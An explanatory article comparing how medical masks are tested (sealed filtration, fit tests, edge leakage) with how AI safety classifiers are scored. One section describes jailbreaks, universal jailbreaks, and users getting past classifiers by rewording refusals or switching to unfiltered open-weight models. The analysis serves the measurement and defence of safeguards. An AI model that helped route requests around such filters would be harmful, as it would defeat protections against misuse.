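# What mask leakage tests can teach about measuring AI safety filters

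## Mask filters, AI filters and what a rating leaves out

A medical mask is a layer of fibrous material over the nose and mouth that catches particles in the air a person breathes. A safety classifier is an AI model that scores the text going into or coming out of another AI model and blocks text that scores as too harmful. Mask filter tests measure the share of particles the material stops, and classifier tests measure the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches. People who rely on either filter usually want to know how much harm still gets past it. That can be much more than the test result suggests, because some of the harm bypasses the filter in ordinary use, while the test sends everything through it.

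### Two ways into a mask

When someone inhales, the pressure behind the mask falls slightly below the pressure of the room, which draws air in. Some of the air flows through the material, and the rest flows through gaps between the mask and the face, often beside the nose or along the cheeks. *Penetration* is whatever passes through the material uncaught, and *leakage* is whatever gets in through the gaps.

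Mask researchers use these words loosely. For example, *The protective performance of reusable cloth face masks, disposable procedure masks* measures "total inward leakage", which includes particles that pass through the fabric as well as those that enter through gaps. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two paths need different fixes, such as a better fabric for the first and a bendable nose wire for the second.

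A fabric that filters better can make a mask leak more. A thicker filter with narrower channels catches more, but it also resists the flow of air. In *Side-leakage of face mask*, Persson (2021) explains that high resistance makes some of the air leak between the filter and the skin. In *The critical importance of mask seals on respirator performance*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) calculate how air divides between the material and the gap when the same pressure difference drives it through both. Through the material, the speed of the air rises in proportion to the pressure difference (Darcy's law, the standard rule for slow flow through a porous material). Through the gap, it rises with the square root of the pressure difference (from Bernoulli's equation). A denser material needs a larger pressure difference to let the same breath through, which also drives more air through the gap. In *Mathematical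 modelling of face coverings for virus protection*, Shirley, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) model breathing out rather than in, and find that a mask material has a best permeability. If the material is less permeable than that, the extra leakage outweighs the extra filtering.

The share of particles that gets in is then a sum with one term for each path. *An upper bound on one-to-one exposure to infectious human respiratory particles* gives the formula, which in simplified letters is:

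share getting in = (m × P) + (e × L)

Here m is the share of the air that goes through the material, and e is the share that goes around the edge. P is the share of particles that the material fails to catch, and L is the share of particles entering the gap that get through it. Xu and colleagues in effect set L to 1, which is cautious because some particles settle out on the way.

Suppose a mask's material stops 95% of particles and a tenth of the air leaks in around the edge. Then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, so 14.5% of the particles get in, nearly three times the 5% the material's rating suggests. A material that stops 99% lowers this only to 10.9%. Keeping the old material and shrinking the leak to 2% of the air lowers it to 6.9%.

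The filter material still matters. In *A Quantitative Assessment of the Total Inward Leakage of NaCl Aerosol*, Rengasamy, Eimer and Szalajda sealed two respirator models and two surgical masks to a manikin's head and let air in through holes of known size. Models with better filters generally let in fewer particles, counting those that came through the holes, but with the largest holes both respirators and the better surgical mask performed about the same. *Properties of materials considered for improvised masks* (2020) argues that there is little point in building a homemade mask from high-grade filter material because poor fit will dominate. Both findings are consistent with the formula, in which material matters most when e is small.

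Official ratings deal with the two paths unevenly. The best-known respirator, the N95, has a filter that catches at least 95% of the test particles. But NIOSH, the US agency that approves it, warns in *Understanding Filtration Efficiency Testing and Fit Testing in Filtering Facepiece Respirators (FFRs)* (2021) that filtration efficiency alone does not guarantee protection. US employers must therefore also give a fit test to each worker who must wear a respirator before they first use it. They repeat the test at least once a year because faces change.

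Surgical masks get no fit test. The standards for them (EN 14683 in Europe, ASTM F2100 in the United States) rate the material, and Shirley and colleagues point out that the rules set no limit on leakage. Three of that paper's six authors have a commercial interest in this criticism, because they work for a company whose more permeable neck covering gets no credit under those rules. But Xu and colleagues also describe mask classification standards as treating the fit as tight and excluding the gaps.

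A filter's rating also depends on what it is tested against. *A Good Seal*, by Metzler, Spelce and colleagues, calls "filter efficiency" meaningless without its test conditions and quotes a 1940 US Bureau of Mines report: "Chicken wire is 100 per cent efficient against chickens ..." NIOSH deliberately tests with particles that are hard to catch, at high air speeds, so the material of an N95 usually filters better at work than in the laboratory. The rating is therefore conservative about the material, but it doesn't measure leaks around the edge of the mask.

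### What a safety classifier does

The company that runs a chatbot surrounds the language model with other software, some of which is there to prevent harm. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but a classifier used as a content filter is a separate check, and it can block an answer even when the model doesn't refuse. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe such filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. Many authors call these filters "guardrails".

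*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple AI filter. A classifier predicts a risk score from the user's prompt and the model's answer. If the score is above a threshold, a refusal replaces the answer; otherwise the user gets the original answer. A question about high-school chemistry might score 0.02 and a request for help purifying a restricted chemical 0.97. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter allows the first and blocks the second. Problems arise with exchanges that score closer to the threshold, such as 0.4 or 0.6.

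The classifier can check either the prompt or the answer. If it checks the prompt, it can stop a request before the model generates anything, but it sees only the question. If it checks the answer, it scores what the model has actually produced. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that has one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier produces a new score with every token (a word or a piece of a word), so it can cut an answer off partway.

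A classifier can also cover the whole exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier pair with a single classifier that scores the prompt first, then the growing answer together with the prompt. They did this because some answers look harmless until one sees the question. The single classifier used about 50% more computing than the pair, before later changes reduced the amount. Some guardrails also check the history of a session. *SoK* (2025), a systematic comparison of guardrails, distinguishes these from checks on single tokens and checks on a whole prompt or answer.

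A classifier can let harmful text through (missed harm) or block a harmless request (a wrong refusal). *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests filters for AI agents that act in physical surroundings, counts these errors separately. Its bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never steps in, and its false positive rate is the share of safe instructions that the guardrail wrongly intercepts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta, on a curated set of violations. The classifier missed 15% of them and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless material.

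Neither figure means much without the other. A classifier that blocked everything would miss no harm, but nobody would use the product. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also turns away more harmless users. In practice, developers often decide first how many refusals to accept, and that choice determines how much harm the classifier misses. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless conversations a day would refuse about ten thousand of them.

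A *jailbreak* is a way of asking that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. A *universal jailbreak* works on most or all of the harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues worry about these most, because a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to do something like make a chemical weapon. In *red teaming*, people or programs test a safeguard by trying to defeat it and adapting to what they see.

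### Does the test score overstate the protection?

Missed harm, where the classifier checks a harmful text but doesn't catch it, corresponds to penetration through a mask's filter. Leakage corresponds to requests that never reach the company's classifier. For example, a company may run its classifier on its chat app but not on another product. A user can also go to another company's model, or download an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can copy) and run it without a classifier.

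A user who rewords a request, unlike one who goes elsewhere, still sends it through the classifier, so a reworded prompt that succeeds counts as penetration. An ordinary test may miss this kind of penetration, because many classifier scores come from a fixed test set of labelled prompts, while a real user who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again.

If a mask's filter rating overstates the protection it gives when worn, does a classifier's test score also overstate its protection once users can choose how and where to ask?

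A filter's rating may not show how well it protects in use. *Properties of materials considered for improvised masks* reports that the fit factor (the particle concentration outside a worn mask divided by the concentration inside) is above 100 for a properly fitted N95 and below 3 for a typical, poorly fitted surgical mask, even though their materials filter about equally well. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifier system blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but that a bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak.

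A test of one part can also err the other way. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) complains that earlier studies of jailbreaks had tested models alone, without the filters that usually surround them. With filters on both prompts and answers, at least one filter could detect nearly every technique in the study. Those earlier studies would have made real products look weaker than they are. (How much weaker is hard to say, since a product is protected only by the filters it actually runs, and "at least one" of several is a generous standard.)

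A denser mask fabric pushes more air around the edge, which follows from the flow equations. A stricter threshold on an AI filter might similarly push more users to other products, since people have a reason to try a different chatbot if one keeps refusing them. This is a guess about user behaviour, and somebody would have to measure it.

AI safeguards also have no accepted equivalent of the fit test. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models and deployments. Bengio and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

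Research on masks and research on AI filters have developed separately, and nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of the two kinds of filter. The closest thing in the AI literature is the "Swiss cheese" model, which Sharma and colleagues borrow from the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* also includes it as a diagram of layered AI defences. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and several slices together stop most of what any single slice would let through. The model shows penetration well, but in the usual drawing every hazard has to cross every slice, which leaves out requests that go to a product with no classifier.

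## Testing mask material with the edges sealed

To measure how well a mask material filters, a laboratory clamps a piece of it across a stream of air, so that no air can go around it, and counts the particles that get through. The share of test particles that the material stops is its *sealed efficiency*. This measure is like a classifier's score on a fixed set of prompts, and it depends heavily on which particles the tester uses.

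### The bacterial test

The European standard for surgical masks is EN 14683, from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. Its current edition, CEN's *Medical face masks* (2025), describes a filtration test with live *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria:

1. The laboratory cuts at least five samples from finished masks, each at least 10 cm square with all the layers in their original order, and keeps them in humid air for at least four hours.
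2. A nebuliser turns a diluted bacterial culture into droplets that average 3 micrometres across, and the droplets enter a glass chamber.
3. A pump draws air from the chamber at 28.3 litres a minute through a stack of six perforated grids, each with a plate of nutrient jelly under it. The largest droplets land on the first plate and the smallest on the last.
4. The first run has no mask material in the way. The bacteria flow for one minute and the air for one minute more. This run should yield between 1,200 and 3,500 colonies.
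5. The technician puts in fresh plates, clamps a sample across the inlet with the inside of the mask facing the bacteria, and repeats the run. After the last sample comes a second run without material, then one without bacteria to check for contamination.
6. The plates spend 20 to 52 hours in an incubator at 37 °C, and the technician counts the colonies that grow.

The bacterial filtration efficiency B, as a percentage, is

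B = 100 × (C − T) / C

where C is the average count from the two runs without material and T is the count with the sample in place. If 2,000 colonies grow without the mask and 40 with it, B is 100 × 1,960 / 2,000, or 98%.

Forty is a small count, and chance alone would often move it by about six in either direction, or 0.3 of a percentage point. If a material's true efficiency were exactly 98%, about half its samples would fail. CEN requires every sample to reach the limit, so manufacturers need a material whose true efficiency is somewhat above 98%.

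The limits depend on the type of mask:

| | Type I | Type II | Type IIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial filtration efficiency | at least 95% | at least 98% | at least 98% |
| Breathing resistance | at most 200 Pa | at most 200 Pa | at most 300 Pa |
| Splash resistance | not required | not required | at least 16 kPa |

Type I is for patients and the public, mainly in epidemics, and the committee proposes to drop it at the next revision. Types II and IIR are for medical staff. Breathing resistance is the pressure difference, in pascals, across a small circle of the material while air flows through it. Jones and Rempel (2021), in *Standards for Surgical Respirators and Masks*, give the flow as 8 litres a minute through 4.9 cm². The limit on resistance keeps the mask breathable and also reduces leakage a little by ruling out the densest materials.

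### The American standard and its change of particle

The American counterpart, ASTM F2100, has three levels. A summary table in Nelson Labs' *Medical Face Mask Tests and Requirements* (2025) gives the same minimums for bacterial filtration as in Europe, 95% for Level 1 and 98% for Levels 2 and 3. The levels also differ in the pressure of synthetic blood that the material must withstand (80, 120 or 160 mmHg).

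F2100 adds a second filtration test with much smaller particles. Until 2023 these were latex spheres 0.1 micrometres across, and a material had to stop 95% of them for Level 1 or 98% for the higher levels. *Systematic experimental comparison of particle filtration efficiency test methods for commercial respirators* (Corbin, Smallwood and colleagues, 2021) lists the permitted air speed as 0.5 to 25 cm per second, a fiftyfold range. The method also recommended, but did not require, removing excess electric charge from the particles. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the method and report quite different scores for the same material.

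In 2023 ASTM replaced the latex spheres with salt particles and specified the test conditions more tightly. The same materials scored lower on salt, so the committee lowered the limits to 80% for Level 1 and 85% for Levels 2 and 3, according to *ASTM F2100-26*, a history of the standard by Nelson Labs, a company that runs these tests. The current edition, from March 2026, keeps the same tests and limits. Since July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted only salt results for particle filtration, according to Nelson Labs' *ASTM F2100 Medical Face Mask Standard Now Measures Filtration Efficiency Using Sodium*.

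A drop from 98% to 85% looks like a weaker requirement, but it probably isn't one. Sipkens, Corbin and colleagues (2022), in *Particle filtration efficiency measured using sodium chloride and polystyrene latex sphere test*, compared the two methods on 5,820 samples from 582 production lots, all from one manufacturer. They fitted a curve to the results:

latex penetration = 0.0667 × (salt penetration)^0.828

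with both penetrations in percent. A material that just meets the 85% limit lets through 15% of the salt. The curve then predicts that about 0.6% of the latex would get through, which is an efficiency of 99.4%. For this manufacturer's masks, 85% on salt is therefore harder to reach than 98% on latex. Sipkens and colleagues warn that the relationship could change with other filter materials, or with the same material carrying a different electric charge.

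The American limit on breathing resistance changed in a similar way. In 2025 the Level 1 limit rose from 5.0 to 24.5, although masks had not become harder to breathe through. The old calculation wrongly divided the pressure by the area of the test sample, and Nelson Labs explains that the new one omits that step.

### Why the particle, its charge and the air speed matter

The newer American mask test is based on the one NIOSH uses to approve N95 respirators. In the NIOSH test, the laboratory seals a whole respirator to a plate and draws air carrying salt particles through it at 85 litres a minute, roughly the rate at which a person breathes in during hard work. Half of the particles are smaller than 0.075 micrometres across. According to Corbin and colleagues, each respirator first spends about 25 hours in warm, humid air, and the test continues until 200 mg of salt has reached the filter.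 Light-scattering instruments measure the particles in the air before and after the filter.

A salt particle of that size is about one fortieth the diameter of a droplet in the bacterial test. Fibres catch large and small particles in different ways. A large particle has too much momentum to follow the air around a fibre, so it hits the fibre. Air molecules knock a very small particle off the air's path, and it hits a fibre by chance. Particles in between are too light for the first process and too heavy for the second to work well, so they get through most easily. Corbin and colleagues put this most penetrating size at 0.03 to 0.3 micrometres for typical filters. The salt and latex particles fall in that range, while the bacterial droplets are ten times the size of its upper limit.

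Masks catch the very smallest particles well and are worst at catching particles of some middle size, which a tester who wants a cautious result has to find. The Bureau of Mines' line about chicken wire and sparrows is misleading in this one respect, because smaller birds get through wire more easily.

Charge matters because fibres attract charged particles, and spraying a liquid into droplets tends to leave them charged. NIOSH requires laboratories to neutralise the salt, which reduces its charge to a low and predictable level. The bacterial test has no such step. Air speed matters because slower air gives small particles more time to drift into a fibre. When Corbin and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time, speed and charge changed the measured efficiency most. Charged particles and slower air, both common in latex tests, could each raise it by about 10%. Sipkens and colleagues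 ran both of their tests at 10 cm per second, so speed can't explain the gap they found between latex and salt, and much of it is probably due to charge.

Air moves slightly faster through the material in the bacterial test than in the respirator test, even though the flow rate is lower. The respirator test passes 85 litres a minute through a whole respirator with an area of about 150 cm², which works out at roughly 9 cm per second. The bacterial test passes 28.3 litres a minute through only about 40 cm² of material, which works out at nearly 12 cm per second. Jones and Rempel point to lower flow as one reason why surgical mask tests give higher scores than respirator tests, but given these speeds, the high bacterial scores must be due more to the size and charge of the droplets.

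### Nine masks tested again

In *Surgical mask filter and fit performance*, Oberg and Brosseau (2008) measured how much difference this makes for masks on sale. They bought nine kinds of mask used in hospitals and dental clinics, sealed them to a metal plate and tested at least three of each. One test used neutralised salt at 84 litres a minute, following the NIOSH method. Another used neutralised latex spheres of three sizes at 6 litres a minute, about the breathing rate of a person at rest. The largest spheres, at 3.1 micrometres, were close in size to the droplets in the bacterial test.

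| Mask | Manufacturer's bacterial efficiency | Salt that got through | 3.1-micrometre latex that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dental) | not available | 90% | 67% |
| B (dental) | 95% | 53% | 0.6% |
| C (dental) | 95% | 77% | 38% |
| D (hospital) | at least 99% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| E (hospital) | at least 96% | 37% | 0.1% |
| F (hospital) | at least 96% | 29% | under 0.1% |
| G (hospital) | at least 99% | 10% | under 0.1% |
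| H (hospital) | at least 99% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| I (hospital) | at least 99% | 32% | under 0.1% |

In a shortened version of the NIOSH test, only mask H kept salt penetration below the 5% that NIOSH allows for an N95. Mask C, which had a bacterial filtration rating of 95%, stopped 23% of the salt.

The four masks rated at 99% or better let through between 4% and 32% of the salt, an eightfold spread that doesn't appear in their bacterial scores. Nearly any decent hospital mask stops nearly every 3-micrometre droplet, so a test with such droplets can identify a bad material but can't rank the good ones. A classifier test made up of easy prompts would have the same weakness.

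Oberg and Brosseau relied on the manufacturers' figures for the bacterial test instead of repeating it. This matters for mask C, which let through 38% of latex spheres about as large as the bacterial droplets, so particle size can't fully explain its high rating. The charge on the droplets may have helped it in the bacterial test. The faster air may have helped too, because large particles hit fibres harder at higher speed. The manufacturer's figure may also have been too high. Nine masks bought before 2008 are a poor guide to today's market, but the physics behind the gap hasn't changed.

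### What the standards do about leakage

The bacterial test reflects the main purpose of a surgical mask, which CEN gives as protecting patients from the larger particles that come out of the wearer's mouth. This is why the inside of the sample faces the bacteria. Even for that purpose, 3 micrometres may not be the right size. Oberg and Brosseau cite one study in which the particles people gave off averaged 0.32 micrometres. Corbin and colleagues note that larger particles make up most of the mass a person breathes out, but the smaller ones may be more likely to carry pathogens.

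In the introduction to the 2025 edition, CEN acknowledges that leakage around the mask can affect how well it blocks particles, especially small ones. The design clause calls for a means of fitting the mask closely over the nose, mouth and chin. A note adds that these masks are not expected to seal tightly, and that unless leakage is measured, "the total leakage is not well defined." Annex E, a non-binding explanation of the committee's reasoning, has separate entries on "leakage around the medical face mask" and "bypass leakage". The performance requirements cover filtration, breathing resistance, splashes, microbial cleanliness and biocompatibility, but not leakage in either direction.

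The guidance for users in Annex A recommends protective equipment such as respirators for workplaces with an airborne hazard. It also explains why more particles often leak in than out. Breath leaves the mouth as a fast jet, which drives more particles into the material, and droplets then evaporate and shrink in the room, which makes them harder to filter on the way in.

A standard for masks meant to protect the patient can reasonably omit a limit on what the wearer inhales. The lack of a limit on outward leakage is harder to understand, since the patient is exposed to whatever the surgeon breathes out past the edges. In the laboratory, a leak counts as a fault in the test. If a mask is too stiff to seal in the apparatus, CEN requires the laboratory to measure its filtration by another valid method.

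The American standard has moved a little further. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Performance of Materials Used in Medical Face Masks* (2023) covered only the materials and explicitly excluded the seal against the face. Its successor, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Medical Face Masks* (2026), applies to the whole product, including how much of the face it must cover. According to Nelson Labs, the new design requirements include features intended to reduce leakage. But the scope still excludes inward and outward leakage around the edge, so manufacturers must include these features but don't have to show how much the mask leaks.

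The European committee is also drafting a separate standard that would set numerical leakage levels for masks that protect both the wearer and other people. CEN's *Respiratory infection prevention devices for self- and third-party protection* (2025) calls for tests on 15 people and sorts masks into five levels by the share of particles that gets inside, from more than 20% at the lowest level to at most 1% at the highest. The draft also has three levels for particles that get out, but the limit for each is still "tba".

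## Testing a mask as it is worn

To measure how well a mask protects its wearer, a tester has to put it on a face and compare the particle levels inside and outside the mask. The share of particles kept out is the mask's *worn efficiency*, also called "fitted filtration efficiency" or "total filtration efficacy". It accounts for both penetration and leakage, and it can be less than half the same mask's sealed efficiency.

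### The fit test

In a quantitative fit test, one tube draws air from inside the mask through a small port in the material, and another draws air from just outside. An instrument counts the particles in both streams while the wearer goes through a set of exercises. California Department of Industrial Relations' *Appendix A to Section 5144* (2024) gives the procedure that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, accepts. The standard exercises are:

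1. breathing normally
2. breathing deeply
3. turning the head from side to side, and inhaling at each side
4. moving the head up and down, and inhaling while looking up
5. talking, for example reading a set passage about rainbows
6. grimacing
7. bending over
8. breathing normally again

The grimace lasts 15 seconds and each of the other exercises lasts a minute. Before the test, the wearer picks a comfortable respirator from several models and sizes and keeps it on for at least five minutes. Nobody with stubble under the seal may take the test. Adjusting the respirator once the exercises begin voids the result. Without that rule, a wearer could press the nosepiece down each time it slipped, and the test would show a better fit than the wearer gets on an ordinary working day.

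The score is the fit factor, the ratio of the outside count to the inside count. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines it as an estimate of how well a particular respirator fits a specific individual. Tomkins, Dulai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the fitted filtration efficiency of cloth masks, medical masks and respirators*, convert it to a percentage:

worn efficiency = 1 − 1 / fit factor

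A fit factor of 4 means the mask keeps out 75% of particles, and a fit factor of 100 means 99%. A half-mask respirator, which covers the nose and mouth but not the eyes, needs at least 100 to pass.

An N95 can pass even though its material only has to stop 95% of the particles in the certification test. One reason is that the certification test is harder on the material than ordinary breathing. Another is that fit-testing instruments have an N95 setting that counts only particles the material catches almost completely, so nearly all the particles counted inside the mask must have leaked in. Tomkins and colleagues turned this setting off to count a wider range of particles, so their figures include penetration through the material as well as leakage.

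Small details of the test equipment can affect who passes. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, compared a sampling port flush with the mask material and one that extends further into the mask. A wearer who passes with a score of 115 on the flush port might have failed with 99 on the extended one, and HSE regards such a pass as false.

Employers can also use a test that needs no particle counter. The wearer puts a hood over the respirator and does most of the same exercises while the tester sprays saccharin into the hood. A wearer who tastes something sweet has failed. This test gives a pass or a fail but no fit factor.

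### Total inward leakage

A fit test covers one person wearing one respirator. To approve a model for sale, European regulators need a result that covers many faces, so EN 149, the standard for disposable respirators, requires a test on a panel of people. DGUV, the German accident insurance association, describes the kind of booth laboratories use, where people walk on a treadmill and do exercises in air full of fine salt while instruments measure how much salt gets inside the respirator.

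The result is the *total inward leakage*, which equals 100% minus the worn efficiency. It counts particles from every path, including any exhalation valve. Ten people do five exercises each, which gives 50 results. According to Centexbel's *What are the testing procedures and requirements for FFP respiratory masks?*, at least 46 of the 50 must be no higher than 25% for an FFP1 respirator, 11% for an FFP2 and 5% for an FFP3. There is also a limit on averages, which *Risk of SARS-CoV-2 transmission by aerosols, the rational use of masks* gives as 8% for an FFP2.

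On its own, the rule of 46 in 50 would let a respirator model pass even if one of the ten people exceeded the limit in four of the five exercises. The respirator also may not fit someone outside the panel. In the University of Cambridge's *Proper fit of face masks is more important than material, study suggests*, none of the N95s fitted more than three of the seven volunteers. The volunteers also checked the fit themselves, as many hospitals ask staff to do, but these checks were unreliable because wearers often can't feel a small leak.

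### Why a better filter may not help

The earlier formula for the share of particles getting in becomes simpler if every particle in the leaking air reaches the wearer. With p for the share of particles that the material lets through, and L now for the share of air that enters at the edge, it is:

total penetration = (1 − L)p + L

Subtracting this from 1 gives a worn efficiency of (1 − L)(1 − p), which can't exceed 1 − L however good the filter is.

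Suppose a mask's material stops 98% of particles, but 30% of the air the wearer inhales leaks in around the edge. The mask as worn stops 0.70 × 0.98, or 68.6%, of particles. Switching to a material that stops 99.9% lets one-twentieth as many particles through the material, but raises the overall figure only to 69.9%. Keeping the original material and halving the leak raises it to 83.3%. The same calculation applies to an AI filter that some requests bypass.

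A leak of 30% is realistic for a surgical mask. In one experiment, 20 health care workers wore ordinary surgical masks, and an average of 29.5% of the test particles got in. The researchers then removed the straps, refolded the masks and taped the edges to the workers' faces, and the average fell to 1.8%. If the tape closed every gap, that 1.8% came through the material, and the formula gives an original leak of about 28% of the air. An N95 respirator let in 0.7%. So the surgical mask's material was nearly good enough to match a respirator, at least for the very small particles in this test, and most of the particles that got into the untaped masks came in around the loose edge.

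The example so far has assumed that a new filter leaves the leak unchanged. But a filter that is harder to breathe through sends more air around the edge. If the filter and the gap are parallel paths, and the flow along each equals the pressure difference divided by that path's resistance, the share that enters at the edge is

L = filter resistance / (filter resistance + gap resistance)

A leak of 0.30 means that the ratio of the filter's resistance to the leak's is 3 to 7. If the 99.9% material is twice as hard to breathe through, the ratio becomes 6 to 7, and L rises to 6/13, or 0.46. The worn efficiency is then 7/13 × 0.999, or 53.8%, which is about 15 percentage points lower than before, even though the new filter material is much better.

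| Material stops | Air entering at the edge | Worn efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30% | 68.6% |
| 99.9%, same resistance | 30% | 69.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 83.3% |
| 99.9%, double the resistance | 46% | 53.8% |

The last row probably exaggerates the fall in worn efficiency. Under the square-root rule for flow through a gap, L rises only to 0.39 and the worn efficiency falls to 60.5%, still lower than with the original filter. The calculation also assumes the gap stays the same size, but breathing in tends to pull a mask against the face. A better material need not be twice as hard to breathe through, because manufacturers can also improve a filter by giving its fibres an electric charge.

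### Does this happen with real masks?

In *A Simple Method to Quantify Outward Leakage of Medical Face Masks*, Chiera, Cristoforetti and colleagues (2022) measured how much air passes through a mask and how much leaks around its edges. They put eight masks and two respirators on a rigid plastic head that blew air out at a steady rate, and recorded the pressure at its mouth. They then taped the edges down and repeated the measurements, which gave the resistance of the material alone. From that resistance and the pressure behind the untaped mask, they could calculate how much air had gone through the material and, by subtraction, how much had leaked.

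The worst mask in the test had two layers of tightly woven cotton that stopped 96% of bacterial droplets. Its breathing resistance was more than five times the limit then set by the European standard for surgical masks, and 85% to 95% of the air escaped around it, despite a wire over the nose. Its efficiency as worn was between 5% and 15%. A three-layer community mask with very low resistance and no nosepiece leaked 10% to 43% of the air, depending on the airflow. It did better than all four surgical masks and, at medium and high flows, better than one of the respirators.

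A larger, later study by Chiera, Cristoforetti and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Total Filtration Efficiency of Surgical and Community Face Masks*, used the same method on 50 models and found worn efficiencies from 5% to 73%. Masks that were harder to breathe through tended to do worse, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.61 depending on the flow. The number of layers by itself made no clear difference. When the researchers removed the nosepieces from 26 of the masks, the median worn efficiency at the medium flow fell from 28% to 21%. In the statistical model they then fitted to all the results, extra layers improved a mask only if it had a nosepiece.

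The parallel-path formula suggests why. Suppose one layer of fabric stops half the particles, and adding a second stops 75% but doubles the resistance. On a loose mask, where 70% of the air leaks around a single layer, the second layer lowers the worn efficiency from 15% to 13%. On a closer-fitting mask, where 30% leaks, the second layer raises the efficiency from 35% to 40%. On the loose mask, the added resistance diverts enough air through the gaps to outweigh the better filtering.

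These studies are better evidence for ranking masks by leakage than for estimating how much any mask leaks on a person. The plastic head had no soft skin for a mask to settle into. The air flowed outward, which lifts a mask off the face, so the figures don't directly show what a wearer inhales. The researchers also multiplied the share of air that went through the material by the material's score in the bacterial test, instead of counting particles behind a worn mask.

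### A head that breathes

In two papers from February 2026, researchers at North Carolina State University tested masks on a more lifelike head with silicone skin. A breathing machine moves air in and out through its mouth while the head nods, shakes and opens its jaw. Particle counters sample the air inside and outside the mask every minute. Such a head can repeat a fit test more consistently than a person can.

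In *Development of an animatronic headform test method*, Armistead, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) tested ten samples each of six products, then taped five more of each to the head. The taped and untaped tests used the same head, particles and breathing, so their results can be compared directly. The surgical mask scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower untaped, and a pleated cotton mask scored 25 to 32 points lower. At the gentler breathing rate, the N95 stopped about 94% of particles, taped or untaped. At the heavier rate it did somewhat worse, and its score dropped by 17 points when the jaw moved, then partly recovered.

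In the second part of *Development of an animatronic headform test method*, Armistead, Kiryaman and colleagues (2026) refined the method and compared its results for 12 products with those from a conventional sealed test at an outside laboratory. The products included two KN95 respirators, which are made to a Chinese standard, and two "hybrid" cloth coverings with a layer of nanomaterial.

| Product | Sealed efficiency | Worn efficiency |
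|---|---|---|
| N95 | over 99% | 93% |
| KN95, first model | over 99% | 46% |
| KN95, flat-fold model | about 93% | 53% |
| Three medical masks | 72% to 89% | 37% to 45% |
| Better hybrid covering | at most 46% | 57% |

The first KN95 scored at least as well as the N95 when sealed, but it let in about eight times as many particles when worn. Several other products also changed order. The flat-fold KN95 overtook the other KN95, and the better hybrid covering overtook both. When the researchers tightened the ear loops on the medical masks, the masks' scores rose to between 44% and 53%, level with the KN95s. The tighter loops also raised the pressure needed to breathe in, as expected if more of the air was passing through the material.

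Some of these changes are better supported than others. A second operator repeated the test on ten products, using different particle counters. The two operators' results differed by 13 to 25 points for the two KN95s and the one medical mask retested, and by less than 5 points for the other products. How someone puts a KN95 on the head therefore seems to affect the result by more than the seven points between the two models, but it can't account for the 47 points between the first KN95 and the N95.

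The hybrid covering's rise is also doubtful. Its score was higher worn than sealed, which a leak can't cause. The two tests used different air flows, and the particles in the headform test were about twice the diameter of those in the sealed test, which generally makes them easier to catch. In the first paper, which used the same particles in both tests, a KN95-style mask scored higher than a hybrid covering both sealed and worn. Because the headform test used particles that were easier to catch, the KN95s and medical masks probably lost more to leakage than the table suggests.

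The headform comes in one size, so it can't show how results vary between faces. The N95 scored 8 points lower on the headform than in the sealed test, perhaps because that model didn't quite fit the head. Armistead and colleagues also had trouble measuring breathing resistance. The first operator recorded the pressure every five seconds and probably missed the peaks. The second operator recorded it every second and got readings 86 pascals higher on average.

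### Tests on people

Measurements on people give similar results, although most of them involve very few people. In *Filtration Efficiency of Hospital Face Mask Alternatives*, Sickbert-Bennett, Samet and colleagues tested 29 masks and respirators on one man in spring 2020, when hospitals were short of supplies. An N95 kept out 98.5% of particles, a surgical mask with ties 71.5%, and one with ear loops 38.1%. When the man turned his head, visible gaps opened beside the ear-loop mask and its efficiency fell to 21.2%.

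The researchers also tested a few of the products on a woman. The ear-loop mask kept out 26.5% of particles on her and 39.7% on the man in this comparison, while an N95 in the wrong size still kept out more than 90% on either of them. InpharmD's *What does the evidence say on the fitted filtration efficiency* summarises another pandemic experiment, which tested seven consumer masks and five ways of modifying a medical mask, again on one man. Testing on one person makes it quick to compare many products, but a mask that happens to fit that person's face will look better than it is.

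Tomkins and colleagues recruited 12 people, though only four of them took part in the comparison of mask types:

| Mask | Average worn efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two-layer cotton, ear loops or ties | 47% and 54% |
| Medical, ASTM Level 1 (two products) | 52% and 56% |
| Medical, ASTM Level 3 (two products) | 60% and 75% |
| KN95s and similar | 57% to 77% |
| N95 and the Canadian CaN99, without fit testing | 97% to 98% |

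The Level 1 masks were not statistically significantly better than the cotton ones, although their material stops more than 95% of particles in a sealed test and woven cotton stops far fewer. The cotton mask made up for its poorer material with a better fit. Two products certified to Level 3 differed by 15 points. At least two of the KN95-type masks had passed a NIOSH filtration test with their edges glued to a plate, and Tomkins and colleagues attributed the difference between the KN95-type masks and the N95 to design and fit. Both respirators have elastic that goes around the head instead of the ears.

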